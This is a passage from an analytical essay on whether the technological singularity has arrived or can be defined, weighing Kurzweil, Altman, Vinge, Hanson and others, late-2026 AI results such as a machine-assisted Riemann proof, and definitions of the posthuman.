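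One piece of Kelly's evidence, a chart extended by the journalist Kevin Drum, was less sound. The original chart, in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, plots major events in biological and technological evolution with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the points lie close to a straight line. Drum extended the line to the present and found that the singularity should be happening now. Kurzweil's reply to Kelly, *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), called this extension "utterly invalid". Kurzweil was right, because equal steps along such a time axis stand for 1,000 years ago, 100, 10 and 1, so the line never reaches the present, which is just the year chosen as the starting point for counting back. It is odd that Kelly relied on this chart, since he had made much the same point about graphs of this type.

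Kurzweil conceded that exponential growth is smooth, that it looks the same everywhere, and that the singularity "is not a discrete event". But he denied that he had meant a point of infinity. He was comparing it to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary beyond which no light can escape. Density is not infinite at the horizon, but it is very hard for an outsider to see past it. He gave the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it doubled three times, from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took any interest. Ten years later, three doublings took it from 10 million nodes to 80 million and transformed the world, though the two periods look identical on a logarithmic plot.

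This is a good answer to the charge that the singularity is meaningless. No point on an exponential curve is special in itself, but the curve can still cross a threshold set by a fixed quantity in the world. The number of people is limited, and a network of 80 million nodes reaches a noticeable share of them. British coal output passed Wrigley's limit on the energy that plants could supply at some point in the nineteenth century, and mining need not have grown any faster that year. However, Kurzweil does not say what the fixed quantity is. He writes that growth becomes explosive once it "reaches transformative levels", which leaves open whether that level was 10 million nodes or 80 million.

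Lorrey had also written of an "event horizon", but the one he described recedes as people approach it, like the horizon at sea. A black hole's event horizon does not recede, and a traveller can fall through it. According to general relativity, someone who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon, although there would be no way back. So people who notice no moment of crossing cannot tell whether the horizon is still receding ahead of them or they have already crossed it.

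Kelly himself argued later in the same essay that a shift to a new level of organisation is real but imperceptible from within, and gave language and writing as examples. He retold a friend's story about cavemen sitting round a fire 100,000 years ago. One of them tries to get the others to see that they are talking to each other in words, and another accuses him of drinking. Kelly told the story to show that people cannot see such a change while it is happening, but one man in the story does recognise it.

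The technology investor Esther Dyson offered Kelly a better comparison, waking from a dream. She said that waking makes sense looking back, but a dreamer does not know it is possible. Kelly expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary while something new developed, until people slowly recognised that it had been there for a while. This expectation is hard to reconcile with his view that the singularity is meaningless, because if people can eventually recognise that something new has arrived, there must have been an earlier time when it had not.

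### Altman's singularity without a moment

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Takeoff means the moment when AI begins to improve itself, and Fortune (2025) placed Altman among those who expect it to be slow, or at least "slowish". He admitted that robots were not yet walking the streets and that people still died of disease. He called the help AI was giving researchers in building better AI only a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help.

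Altman wrote that people do not feel the crossing because "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. He added that in 2020 the prospect of something close to artificial general intelligence by 2025 would have sounded extraordinary, but that the five years in between had felt much less so.

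His line about vertical and flat restates the constant ratio in everyday language. At 2 per cent annual growth, output will rise over the next century by 6.2 times its present level, but it rose over the past century by only 0.86 times that level. The same contrast holds at every date, so it cannot show that a takeoff has started. A curve looks steep within a human lifetime only if the growth rate is high, so it is also not quite true that progress "always" looks this way. At 0.02 per cent growth, output rises by 2 per cent over the next century and was 2 per cent lower a century ago, so both directions look flat.

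Altman did make a claim that people could check. He expected progress to keep accelerating, and said that the rate would "obviously be quite different" if AI let people do a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. That would be 10 or 120 times the earlier pace, a change in the growth rate rather than just a position on a smooth curve. But this claim was conditional and about the future, whereas he wrote of the event horizon as already behind us.

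Like Lorrey, he thought that people in every age consider their own age normal. He wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would say many of us have fake jobs and are only playing games to entertain ourselves. He hoped the jobs of a thousand years from now would look just as fake to us, and had no doubt they would feel important to the people doing them. Lorrey had taken the same pattern as proof that there is never a moment of crossing.

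Altman went further in "Sam Altman – How to Start a Startup", an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026. According to Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman "Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz" dedi*, the conversation turned to the singularity about 17 minutes in, and Altman said it had been a distant dream at best ten years before. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. "This is the moment." Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, compares these words with the 2025 essay, which describes a gradual transformation in which the singularity "happens bit by bit". The two fit together awkwardly, but Altman may have meant only that the gradual change is happening now.

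Others were talking this way too. In May, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had asked in *Import AI 458* how to get his mind right with "living through the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Elon Musk had been saying since January that the singularity was under way, on the grounds that AI was "already superhuman at many things".

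On a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Within eighteen months he had put us past the event horizon, inside the singularity and just short of it. People speak loosely in interviews, and in December he may have meant full recursive self-improvement, since he talked about it as a button that nobody had yet pressed. But if he had been applying a fixed test, he would have had to admit a mistake when he went from "in" to "on the eve of".

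In the same interview he said that governments would need to limit how far AI could exceed human intelligence, so that people could still understand the future and predict it well. He was worried about a prediction horizon. He did not think the limit would need to be permanent, "because I think people will get smarter". Lorrey gave the same reason in 1998 for expecting the wall to stay ahead of us.

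### Whether Altman changed the meaning

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, replied that "singularity" has a precise meaning, which they take from Vinge's 1993 essay. It requires machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and the system to improve itself repeatedly. They find that current AI does neither and conclude that Altman is wrong.

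The word has never been that precise, as Sandberg's nine meanings show, and even Vinge did not require a machine. Riemer and Peter are also stricter about self-improvement than Good was. They object that a trained model cannot alter itself while it is running and that people start every round of improvement, but Good's ultraintelligent machine only had to design a better successor. Axios used a definition closer to Good's, in which AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. The industry had not met that definition either as of August 2026, because people still selected the research goals, but AI could meet it without ever meeting Riemer and Peter's.

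Riemer and Peter's other argument conflicts with their verdict. They deny that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, because AI vastly exceeds us at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. They say the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". If so, it is neither true nor false that machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and Altman's claim is empty rather than wrong.

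Comparing performance task by task could repair the argument. A machine that beat the best people at every cognitive task would exceed human intelligence, whether or not intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, while one that lost to children at several tasks would not. But the test gives no clear answer for a machine that wins at most tasks and loses at a few, which is the case Musk's phrase "superhuman at many things" describes.

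In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered 'singularity'*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh defined the singularity as the point where AI is transforming civilisation in ways we cannot control or predict, and said he did not believe it had come. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, also wanted to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself. In The Atlantic, by contrast, Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel accepted that a human-made singularity might already be here. "It's not God in the machine; it's us," they wrote, a view closer to Shalizi's than to Vinge's.

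The complaint that Altman has changed the meaning is largely fair. Vinge's concept was about progress that people would find much harder to understand, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's is about losing control. Altman expected that living through the singularity would "feel impressive but manageable". He can use the word in a milder sense, but evidence for the milder singularity is not evidence for the drastic one. Quiroz-Gutierrez overstates the contrast by attributing an "unmistakable break" to Kurzweil, who told Kelly in 2006 that there would be no discrete event. Like Altman, Kurzweil expected a smooth singularity, but he thought people outside it would have great difficulty seeing past it.

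The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the word "gentle". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he accused Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when the default was "for everything to be not fine". The shape of the curve does not settle that dispute, because gradual change can still end in disaster.

In August 2026, Fanie van Rooyen's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* reported on two South African experts who agreed on the test for the singularity but disagreed about whether it had begun. This can happen with a test like Ó hÉigeartaigh's, because two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about how much prediction or control is enough.

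### Showing that nobody has crossed

People can often tell that a threshold has not been crossed, even when there is no exact moment of crossing. No exact moment separates day from night, but anyone who can read a newspaper outdoors without a lamp knows that night has not fallen, because everyone knows what night is like. We can rule out other gradual crossings in the same way, as long as someone has described what lies beyond the threshold well enough for us to tell that we are not there.

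Altman's account is difficult to refute. In 2025 he listed several things that had not happened, including robots in the streets and an end to deaths from disease. These do not count against him, because on his view the singularity arrives bit by bit. A lack of astonishment does not count against him either, because wonders become routine. Yet, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, people could treat each new AI capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. If successes support the claim and failures do not weaken it, nobody could have refuted it in July 2026, or in 1910, when telephones, cars and aircraft were becoming routine.

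Lorrey's claim has the opposite fault, since no event could show that someone had arrived. He and Altman could agree about everything a person sees from inside the change: ordinary life feels normal, the past looks primitive and the future looks steep. They still reach opposite verdicts, so no one can tell from those observations which of them is right.

Altman's remark about research could be a better test, although he did not offer it as one. "A decade's worth of research" is hard to measure, but it refers to the pace of research before 2025, which stays fixed as people get used to new technology. If researchers start doing that much in a year, the growth rate has changed, whether or not anyone is amazed. If it still takes them about ten years in 2035, then by this standard nobody crossed a threshold in 2025, however steep the curve looked at the time.

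## The view that only greater-than-human minds would count

Vernor Vinge thought the decisive change would be the arrival of minds greater than human ones, because the rest of us might be unable to follow what they did. He would not have used the word "singularity" for AI that only let researchers do a decade's work in a year, because people might still understand everything the research produced. By the same test, neither the industrial revolution nor any amount of wealth counts as a singularity.

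### Vinge's two points

Vinge began with a bolder claim. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes a 1983 essay in which Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, after which "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". Fifteen years later he was more careful. Vinge opened his replies to the 1998 commentators with two points, and he repeated them to the Extropians email list on 16 September:

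- Superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress goes on for another few years.
- Progress under superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

These points do not require the new minds to be artificial or to arrive suddenly, and Vinge added that they did not restrict what the later world would be like. In the same post he ranked several futures by likelihood, and he placed second a future with no singularity because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software systems. The phrase "far beyond our understanding" had become "less understandable", which allows for partial understanding. Only the word "qualitatively" remained of the bolder claim, and he did not define it.

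A distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* best explains what he meant. He called a mind like a person's that merely runs very fast "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of life for a dog with a very fast mind would add up to any human insight. He thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

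Vinge's main argument for a change of kind does not quite fit his example of the dog. Animals adapt largely through natural selection, which tests each design on real animals. People can imagine the outcome instead, and Vinge thought that this let them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would take us into a regime as different from the human past as we are from the lower animals. But imagination was a new method, because it let people reject a bad design without building it. Faster machines would only speed that method up, and Vinge himself held that speed would not help the dog.

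### Why Vinge kept the word "singularity"

Three days after Lorrey drew his chart of a wall that always stays ahead, Vinge told the Extropians email list why he did not want to replace "singularity" with "horizon". He expected the change to be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, or even a goldfish and a human. Human minds were flexible enough to learn the new skills and habits that earlier technologies required, but flexibility does not enable a chimpanzee to understand a tax return.

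People's adaptation to industry supports his claim about earlier technologies, but it cannot show that the next change will be too large for people to adapt to. His only support for that claim was the comparison with animals.

Vinge's other reason was that "horizon" implies a traveller who remains the same individual on the way, and he doubted that anyone would. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. He thought the change was too large for the metaphor of a horizon, even though the child includes whatever the embryo was and someone could argue that the embryo has simply been enhanced.

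The comparison is useful for showing that Vinge's change of kind need not be sudden, since an embryo becomes a child gradually, with no exact moment of change. It is weaker as an argument about identity, because a four-cell embryo has no memories or plans to lose, whereas a person who became superhuman would start with both and might keep them. People can also identify with an earlier self they do not remember. Most adults remember nothing of their first two years but still think of the infant they were as themselves.

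Vinge also had a stranger possibility in mind, which he took from distributed computing, where many processes start, divide, combine and stop across a network. He imagined such a system in which some processes were at least as capable as a person. He had developed the idea in an essay for a 1996 science fiction convention, which he attached to his replies. Bacteria exchange genes so freely that even the losers in a competition pass on their solutions, and companies merge and split without destroying what their staff know. He expected superhuman minds to work similarly. They might combine into something very large to solve a hard problem, then break down into "smaller souls", perhaps of merely human size.

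In such a world it would be hard to say who had crossed the threshold. Lorrey's chart requires observers who continue from one stage to the next and still call themselves human, and there might be none. But this objection applies only if superhuman minds resemble distributed software, and Vinge admitted that several of his arguments depended on that assumption.

### Definitions with more conditions

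Later writers turned the concept into a checklist. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, summarised almost a decade of work at the Sapience Project, a London think tank, and concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines three features:

- Acceleration: some quantity, such as economic output or computing power per dollar, grows at an increasing pace.
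- Discontinuity: human history reaches a turning point, beyond which we cannot foresee or understand events.
- Superintelligence: minds appear that are so far beyond ours that measures such as IQ no longer mean anything when applied to them.

Eden and his co-authors left superintelligence out of an earlier definition, in 2013, because they took it to be implied. The longer version is stricter than Vinge's, since he regarded rapid acceleration as only a plausible side effect. He hoped for a slow transition because he thought it would be much safer. If superhuman minds developed over a century while growth stayed steady, this could count as a singularity under Vinge's definition but not under Eden's.

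Other writers drop a different condition. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers defines the term as a rapid increase to far greater than human intelligence, through the cycle Good described. His definition doesn't require the result to be hard to understand. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence, but denies there will be a discontinuity. He sees no reason to think this step is more important, on a cosmic scale, than the earlier appearance of other complex systems.

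Chaisson's position is a problem for the checklist. Eden explains the discontinuity by saying that the emergence of superintelligence marks an event horizon. If superintelligence necessarily brings a discontinuity, the list has only two independent conditions, and Chaisson has contradicted himself. It seems fairer to say that his claim about the future is coherent but may be false. In that case, anyone who wants to include discontinuity in the definition needs separate evidence for it.

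### Whether the human level is special

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the artificial intelligence researcher Toby Walsh (2016) objects to treating human intelligence as a tipping point. He places it on a wide spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human. Because people differ, humans occupy a range on that spectrum, and Walsh asks whether a machine has to pass the average person or the cleverest one who ever lived before runaway growth begins. He expects artificial intelligence to teach a similar lesson about our minds to those of Copernicus, who showed that the Earth was not the centre of the universe, and Darwin, who showed that we differ little from the apes.

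In 2016 he thought superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, but he doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, for example, a machine can improve itself forever without exceeding twice its original intelligence.

One reply is that humans are the only creatures able to design new intelligence, so a machine at our level could do the same. Walsh answers that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, that human-level intelligence is enough to start the runaway. The philosopher Max More had pointed out in the 1998 debate that human-level intelligence already exists in humans, and that cognitive scientists had not used it to make themselves cleverer.

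Walsh's objection is strong against Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines that surpass us at design set off runaway improvement. It is much weaker against Vinge's claim about understanding. Even if human intelligence is not a special level in general, it matters to Vinge's claim because we are the ones who would have to understand the new minds. His criterion is therefore relative to the observer. A chimpanzee could have set a similar one, and our own ancestors would have passed it long ago.

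Walsh's question about which human to use as the standard still needs an answer. If the issue is understanding, the natural standard is the most capable people, given plenty of time, because they can teach others what they learn.

### The dispute over comprehension

In his best-known argument that superhuman minds would be incomprehensible to us, Vinge suggested that we could no more understand them than a goldfish can understand people. Several people in the 1998 debate attacked this analogy, each for a different weakness.

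Hanson argued that people should be able to grasp the general nature of a superhuman mind, even if they could not match it. He did not think that creatures form a single ranking in which each is baffled by those above it. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express almost any claim, and restricted ones, which cannot. On his account, goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. People became capable of general thought when they acquired language, so he denied that superhumans would baffle us as we baffle goldfish.

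Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, added that the sciences of mind already supply concepts for a "zoo of possible minds". Working out how all these minds would interact would be very hard, and, as usual, we could foresee less as the possibilities multiplied. That is different from claiming that we could never acquire the most important concepts.

Another contributor compared us to children trying to understand adults. In *Human Speculation on Posthuman Minds & Motives* (1998), Hanson replied that this comparison supported the opposite conclusion, because children work full time at understanding the adult world and nearly all of them succeed. "When they do, we call them adults," he wrote. But this reply partly supports Vinge's view. Children's brains mature as they learn, so they come to understand adults partly by becoming adults. An adult trying to understand a superhuman mind would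 not develop in this way without some kind of enhancement, and Vinge agreed that enhanced people might cope easily with the change.

Damien Sullivan's argument drew on the Church–Turing thesis from computer science, which holds that a very simple machine can carry out any calculation that follows definite steps, if it has enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and plenty of paper can imitate that machine. Hanson quotes Sullivan's complaint that believers in incomprehensible AI use this thesis to show that a computer can think, then assume that the thinking computer will do something such a machine can't. In his own comment for the debate, Sullivan compared the gap between us and a superhuman mind to the gap between two computers with different amounts of memory. He thought a difference in kind would be like the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence of anything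 that far above us.

The argument is sound within limits, but "enough time" can be very long. A computer that performs a trillion steps a second completes 8.64 × 10¹⁶ steps in a day. A person doing one step every second without sleeping would need about 2.7 billion years to repeat them. A person can also follow every step without understanding the whole, just as someone can do long division correctly without seeing why it works. Sullivan accepted part of this, allowing that some ideas might have too many parts for us to hold in memory.

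Sullivan and Vinge disagree about whether strong superhumanity is possible. Sullivan holds that once a mind is general it can only get faster and larger, so every superhuman mind would be what Vinge called weakly superhuman. Vinge thinks there may be another step above us like the one between the dog and the human. Computer science can show that such a step would not let a machine compute more than a patient person could in principle, but it cannot show that a person would understand the results in a human lifetime.

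The programmer Hal Finney accepted the comparison with lower animals but asked how badly off those animals are. An insect has no understanding as we know it, but evolution has given it a working model of the world. In a post to the Extropians email list, he pointed out that butterflies treat people as large animals to avoid, which is often the right policy, and that lice, fleas and cockroaches have flourished alongside us for a very long time. So people might predict simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

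Bostrom had made a related point, that we might predict what beings devoted to pleasure would build without knowing what their pleasures felt like. Together the two points show that a mind we cannot understand may still be partly predictable. Finney's examples are not very reassuring, however, because a butterfly that can tell someone is approaching with a net still cannot tell that the owners of its meadow have sold the land for a car park.

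The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that some facts constrain any mind. Under relativity, faster-than-light signals would allow messages to the past, so even a superhuman mind probably cannot signal faster than light. In 1982 physicists showed, using only quantum mechanics known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Known physics may imply more such limits. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, sets others. Computer scientists have proved that some solvable problems cannot be solved efficiently on an ordinary computer, and Walsh notes that a faster machine still cannot decide an undecidable problem.

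Nielsen also thought that "unpredictable" was too strong a word. Predicting something means considering some outcomes more likely than others, as people did before the 1996 American election, when Clinton was the clear favourite over Dole. If physics rules out some futures, such as those with faster-than-light messages, we already know something about life after the singularity. But he admitted that these limits were arguably not the interesting ones, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future politics or economics.

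Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher ones, at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. His intuition still favoured the stronger claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In this picture, the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because a vast internal society of simpler processes would sort information and pass the results up to it.

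This concession brings Vinge close to Sullivan's view that large companies are superintelligences run by people with ordinary minds. If such an arrangement counts as superhuman in a machine, Vinge needs to explain why it does not count in a company. He could answer that people can question a company's staff one at a time but might not be able to question the parts of a machine.

The concession mostly satisfied Hanson (1998), who wrote in *Singularity* on 7 September that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable", and granted that future technology might allow radically different styles of thought. He then turned to timing, writing that most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improving their technology. Vinge thought that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson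 wanted an analysis to support that claim.

### Clarke's law and three kinds of bafflement

Much of this dispute depends on what it means for a technology to be beyond someone. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke gave the most famous answer in the 1973 edition of *Profiles of the Future*. His third law holds that any sufficiently advanced technology "is indistinguishable from magic". It describes very well how a forager might feel about a telephone, but it does not say what the forager lacks. People who watch a technology they cannot match may be in any of these positions:

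- They cannot do it, because they lack the tools, materials or organisation.
- They cannot explain it, because they lack the concepts or the facts.
- They could not be taught it, because no amount of instruction would give them the understanding.

The first two can come apart, as surgeons found when they began to use ether in the 1840s. Some examples show how the positions combine:

| Observer and technology | Can do it | Can explain it | Could learn how it works |
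|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon in 1850, with ether | Yes | No | Yes |
| Most people today, with a telephone | Not alone | No | Yes |
| A forager of 12,000 years ago, with a telephone | No | No | Yes |
| A goldfish, with the pump in its tank | No | No | No |

The forager's "yes" is an inference, but good evidence supports it. When Australian gold prospectors entered the New Guinea highlands in the early 1930s, they met hundreds of thousands of people who farmed with stone tools, had neither metal nor writing, and were astonished by aircraft. Within two generations some of their descendants had become pilots and doctors, which required new opportunities to learn but no change in their minds.

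An ancestor seeing modern technology for the first time could not build or explain it, but could learn to. Vinge's change of kind requires something that people could not learn to understand. Clarke's law cannot be used to identify such a change, because a telephone and a truly incomprehensible device would look equally magical to someone who had never seen either. The only way to tell them apart is to try teaching people how they work. Even then, a failure would be hard to interpret, since the pupils might have needed a better teacher or another ten years.

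### AI in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from a formula's estimate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checkers.

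When the proof was announced, nobody could explain it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A person who checked one line of the Lean code every ten seconds, for eight hours a day, would finish in about 16 years. They would have followed each step, as Sullivan claims a human can, but might still not understand why the hypothesis is true.

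This looks like a small instance of Vinge's less understandable progress, but the superhuman mind that was supposed to cause it is much harder to find. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, by his own account, Alpöge steered the work, first in an easier setting and then in one that might let him combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Vinge would not have rejected them because they worked jointly, since his 1993 list of routes to superhuman intelligence included close partnerships between people and computers.

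But Vinge did not think a superhuman result was enough. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He mentioned this as a sign of progress along one route, and still placed the singularity in the future. By the time of the 1998 debate, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, and none of the participants said the threshold had been crossed. The same reasoning applies to mathematics, though it is a much broader field than chess.

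Other evidence from the same months is mixed. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best forecasting bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. The bots improved very rapidly, but a tie with the best people is not superhuman performance. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Patel had written earlier that month that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Neither thinks AI has reached these milestones yet.

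Mathematicians disagree about whether AI will soon surpass them. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, and would propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman called the prediction irresponsible, and argued in October that the creative core of mathematics lies in finding concepts. For example, Abel proved that no general formula using roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher, but Galois transformed algebra by explaining why, using the symmetries of the solutions. Present AI systems pursue objectives that people give them, and Klainerman sees no evidence that they can invent frameworks like Galois's or keep improving themselves without help.

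He may be underestimating them, given how quickly the results have arrived. But even if he is right, his distinction does not count against everything Vinge said. Vinge expected superhuman minds to make progress harder to understand. A machine that finds true theorems without supplying concepts could have the same effect while falling well short of a superhuman mind, so the two developments Vinge linked in 1998 could happen separately.

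It therefore matters which of them is the test. Kevin Kelly, on The Technium, shares Riemer and Peter's objection to ranking minds on a single scale, and it can be answered in the same way, by comparing minds task by task. A test for minds as a whole then requires success at most or all cognitive tasks, and the systems of late 2026 do not meet it. Superhuman results in a few fields would be enough only if the test were about what people can understand. One would then have to show that people could not learn the new results, and the fact that nobody has explained them yet would not be sufficient evidence.

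The Riemann proof does not show that. Mathematicians may find a shorter argument inside it that students can learn, in which case the proof would have been like ether in 1850, which worked before anyone could say why. If they searched for decades and found none, the hypothesis might have no short proof. A superhuman mind would then find the proof just as opaque, because it too would have to work through millions of steps. Better evidence for Vinge would be a machine that solved one problem after another using a compact idea that the best mathematicians could not grasp, even after the machine had spent years teaching them.

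## Defining the posthuman by capability or by separation

Vinge's test depends on whether people could understand the new minds. A threshold could also be set at the point where our own successors, biological or not, would stop being human. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, judges a being by what it can do. The philosopher David Roden, who introduced his account in *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013), instead judges it by whether it can function independently of humans, so a being can pass one test and fail the other.

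### Bostrom's baseline

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity. By this he means a general central capacity far above anything that a current human being can attain without new technological means. He names three general central capacities:

- Healthspan: the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body.
- Cognition: general abilities such as memory, reasoning and attention, and special ones such as understanding music, humour or mathematics.
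- Emotion: the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people.

Bostrom counts a being as posthuman if it has at least one posthuman capacity, so someone who stayed fit for 500 years would qualify even with an ordinary mind. Being able to lift a lorry would probably not be enough, because strength is not on his list of capacities, although he offers the list only as a rough guide. He also does not require posthumans to descend from humans. Perhaps only the word "productive" in his definition of healthspan excludes the bowhead whale, which can live for more than 200 years.

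Bostrom defines posthuman capacities relative to the best human performance rather than the average. He notes that some people already stay healthy and productive until 70, so only someone who wants to remain so far beyond that age wants a posthuman healthspan. He does not say here how far beyond, although he attached numbers to a list of posthuman conditions in 2007.

The word "new" means that the baseline includes existing technology. A person today who has had vaccinations and a university education is still an ordinary human by this definition, because neither is new. In the encyclopedia entry *Posthuman*, Greene (2025) calls Bostrom's definition widely accepted but paraphrases the bar as the most that humans can achieve "without using outside technology". This leaves out both "current" and "new", so the baseline becomes a human with no tools, and many people alive today might already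 exceed it.

"Current" can refer to the people alive when Bostrom wrote his definition or to those alive whenever someone applies it. Suppose each generation raises the maximum healthy age by 10 per cent, starting from 70. After ten increases it is 70 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 182 years. That generation is clearly posthuman compared with people in 2008, but it has gained only a tenth over its parents, as did every generation before it. If the baseline moves with each generation, nobody ever becomes posthuman, for much the same reason that nobody reaches the wall on Lorrey's chart.

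Bostrom seems to intend a fixed baseline. He asks readers to imagine celebrating their 170th birthday, having invented new art forms and learned a language for thoughts that unaugmented humans could not have. Their friends speak the language too. If he were comparing them with their contemporaries, none of them would count as posthuman.

### A Palaeolithic speaker

If the forager of 12,000 years ago had stated the same definition, "current" and "new" would refer to the late Palaeolithic, and it would be an open question whether we are posthuman.

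Vaccines probably do not make us posthuman. They have greatly raised average life expectancy, but Bostrom's definition concerns the maximum. Some foragers lived into their seventies, and their average was low largely because so many children died. Someone who is healthy at 85 today has stayed healthy about a fifth longer than a forager who was healthy at 70, which is a real gain but probably too small to count as posthuman.

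Literacy fits the definition much better. Memory and the understanding of mathematics both count as cognition, and a person who can write can keep an exact record of a thousand conversations or work through a fifty-page proof. A forager could have learned to do these things only by using writing, which would have been a new technological means. So on a literal reading, literate people are posthuman relative to a Palaeolithic speaker. Without their books and notes, they would lose most of the extra memory but keep some of the mathematics.

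Computers make it harder to avoid deciding whether a tool's performance belongs to its user. Almost anyone with a laptop can multiply two twenty-digit numbers instantly, but without it they are no better at arithmetic than a forager would be with the same schooling. If we count the laptop's performance as ours, we are posthuman even to people in 1900. Otherwise, computers have changed very little about us.

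Another test relies on recognition rather than capacities. Nick Nielsen, who writes about the future of civilisation and is not the physicist from the 1998 debate, suggests showing a person of today a range of descendants from millions of years ahead and asking which count as human. He expects some to be easy to accept and others to be repulsive. A forager who met us might be frightened by our aircraft and think our powers superhuman, but still recognise us as people who laugh, quarrel and worry about their children.

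### Lorrey and Hanson revise a definition

Lorrey wanted the definition to include the choice of observer. In October 1998, a month after the debate on Vinge's essay, he objected on the Extropians email list to what he called an "absolutist statement" by Yudkowsky. He preferred to treat transhumanity as an individual's state "relative to the current or past population". He argued that even when uploaded minds and superhuman AI were common, many people would remain unaugmented, and some would live in ways he called "relatively savage". Applying the term to the whole human race would therefore, he thought, be misleading.

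Robin Hanson called this a reasonable point and revised his own definition on 20 October. *Re: Defining Transhumanism* (Hanson, 1998) defines transhumanism as the idea that technology will probably transform the world so much within a few centuries that "we or many of our descendants" will no longer be "human" in many respects, and that this would probably do no harm.

The revision answers only part of Lorrey's objection. "Many of our descendants" allows some people to change while others stay as they are, but Hanson did not name a population to compare those who change with, and he put "human" in quotation marks without defining it. Lorrey's version does require a comparison, but whether a person counts as transhuman then depends on the population chosen. A literate adult in 1998, for example, was transhuman relative to the Palaeolithic population but not relative to their neighbours.

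### Buchanan's long history of enhancement

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that people have been enhancing themselves for thousands of years. In a passage Swan (2011) quotes in a review of *Better Than Human*, he defines an enhancement as "a human action of any kind" that improves a capacity normal people have or gives them a new one. His *Cognitive enhancement and education* (2011) lists literacy, numeracy, computers and the practices of science as examples. He also includes farming techniques and legal and political institutions, according to *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* by Jefferson, Douglas and colleagues.

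Buchanan was mainly answering people who think that drugs, implants and genetic changes raise entirely new moral problems because they act directly on the body. Jefferson and colleagues set out his parallels between the old methods and the new. Both can have irreversible effects, including genetic effects on later generations, and can change which capacities people regard as normal. Dairy farming, for example, favoured people whose genes let them digest milk as adults, an ability that most people in northern Europe now have and think of as normal.

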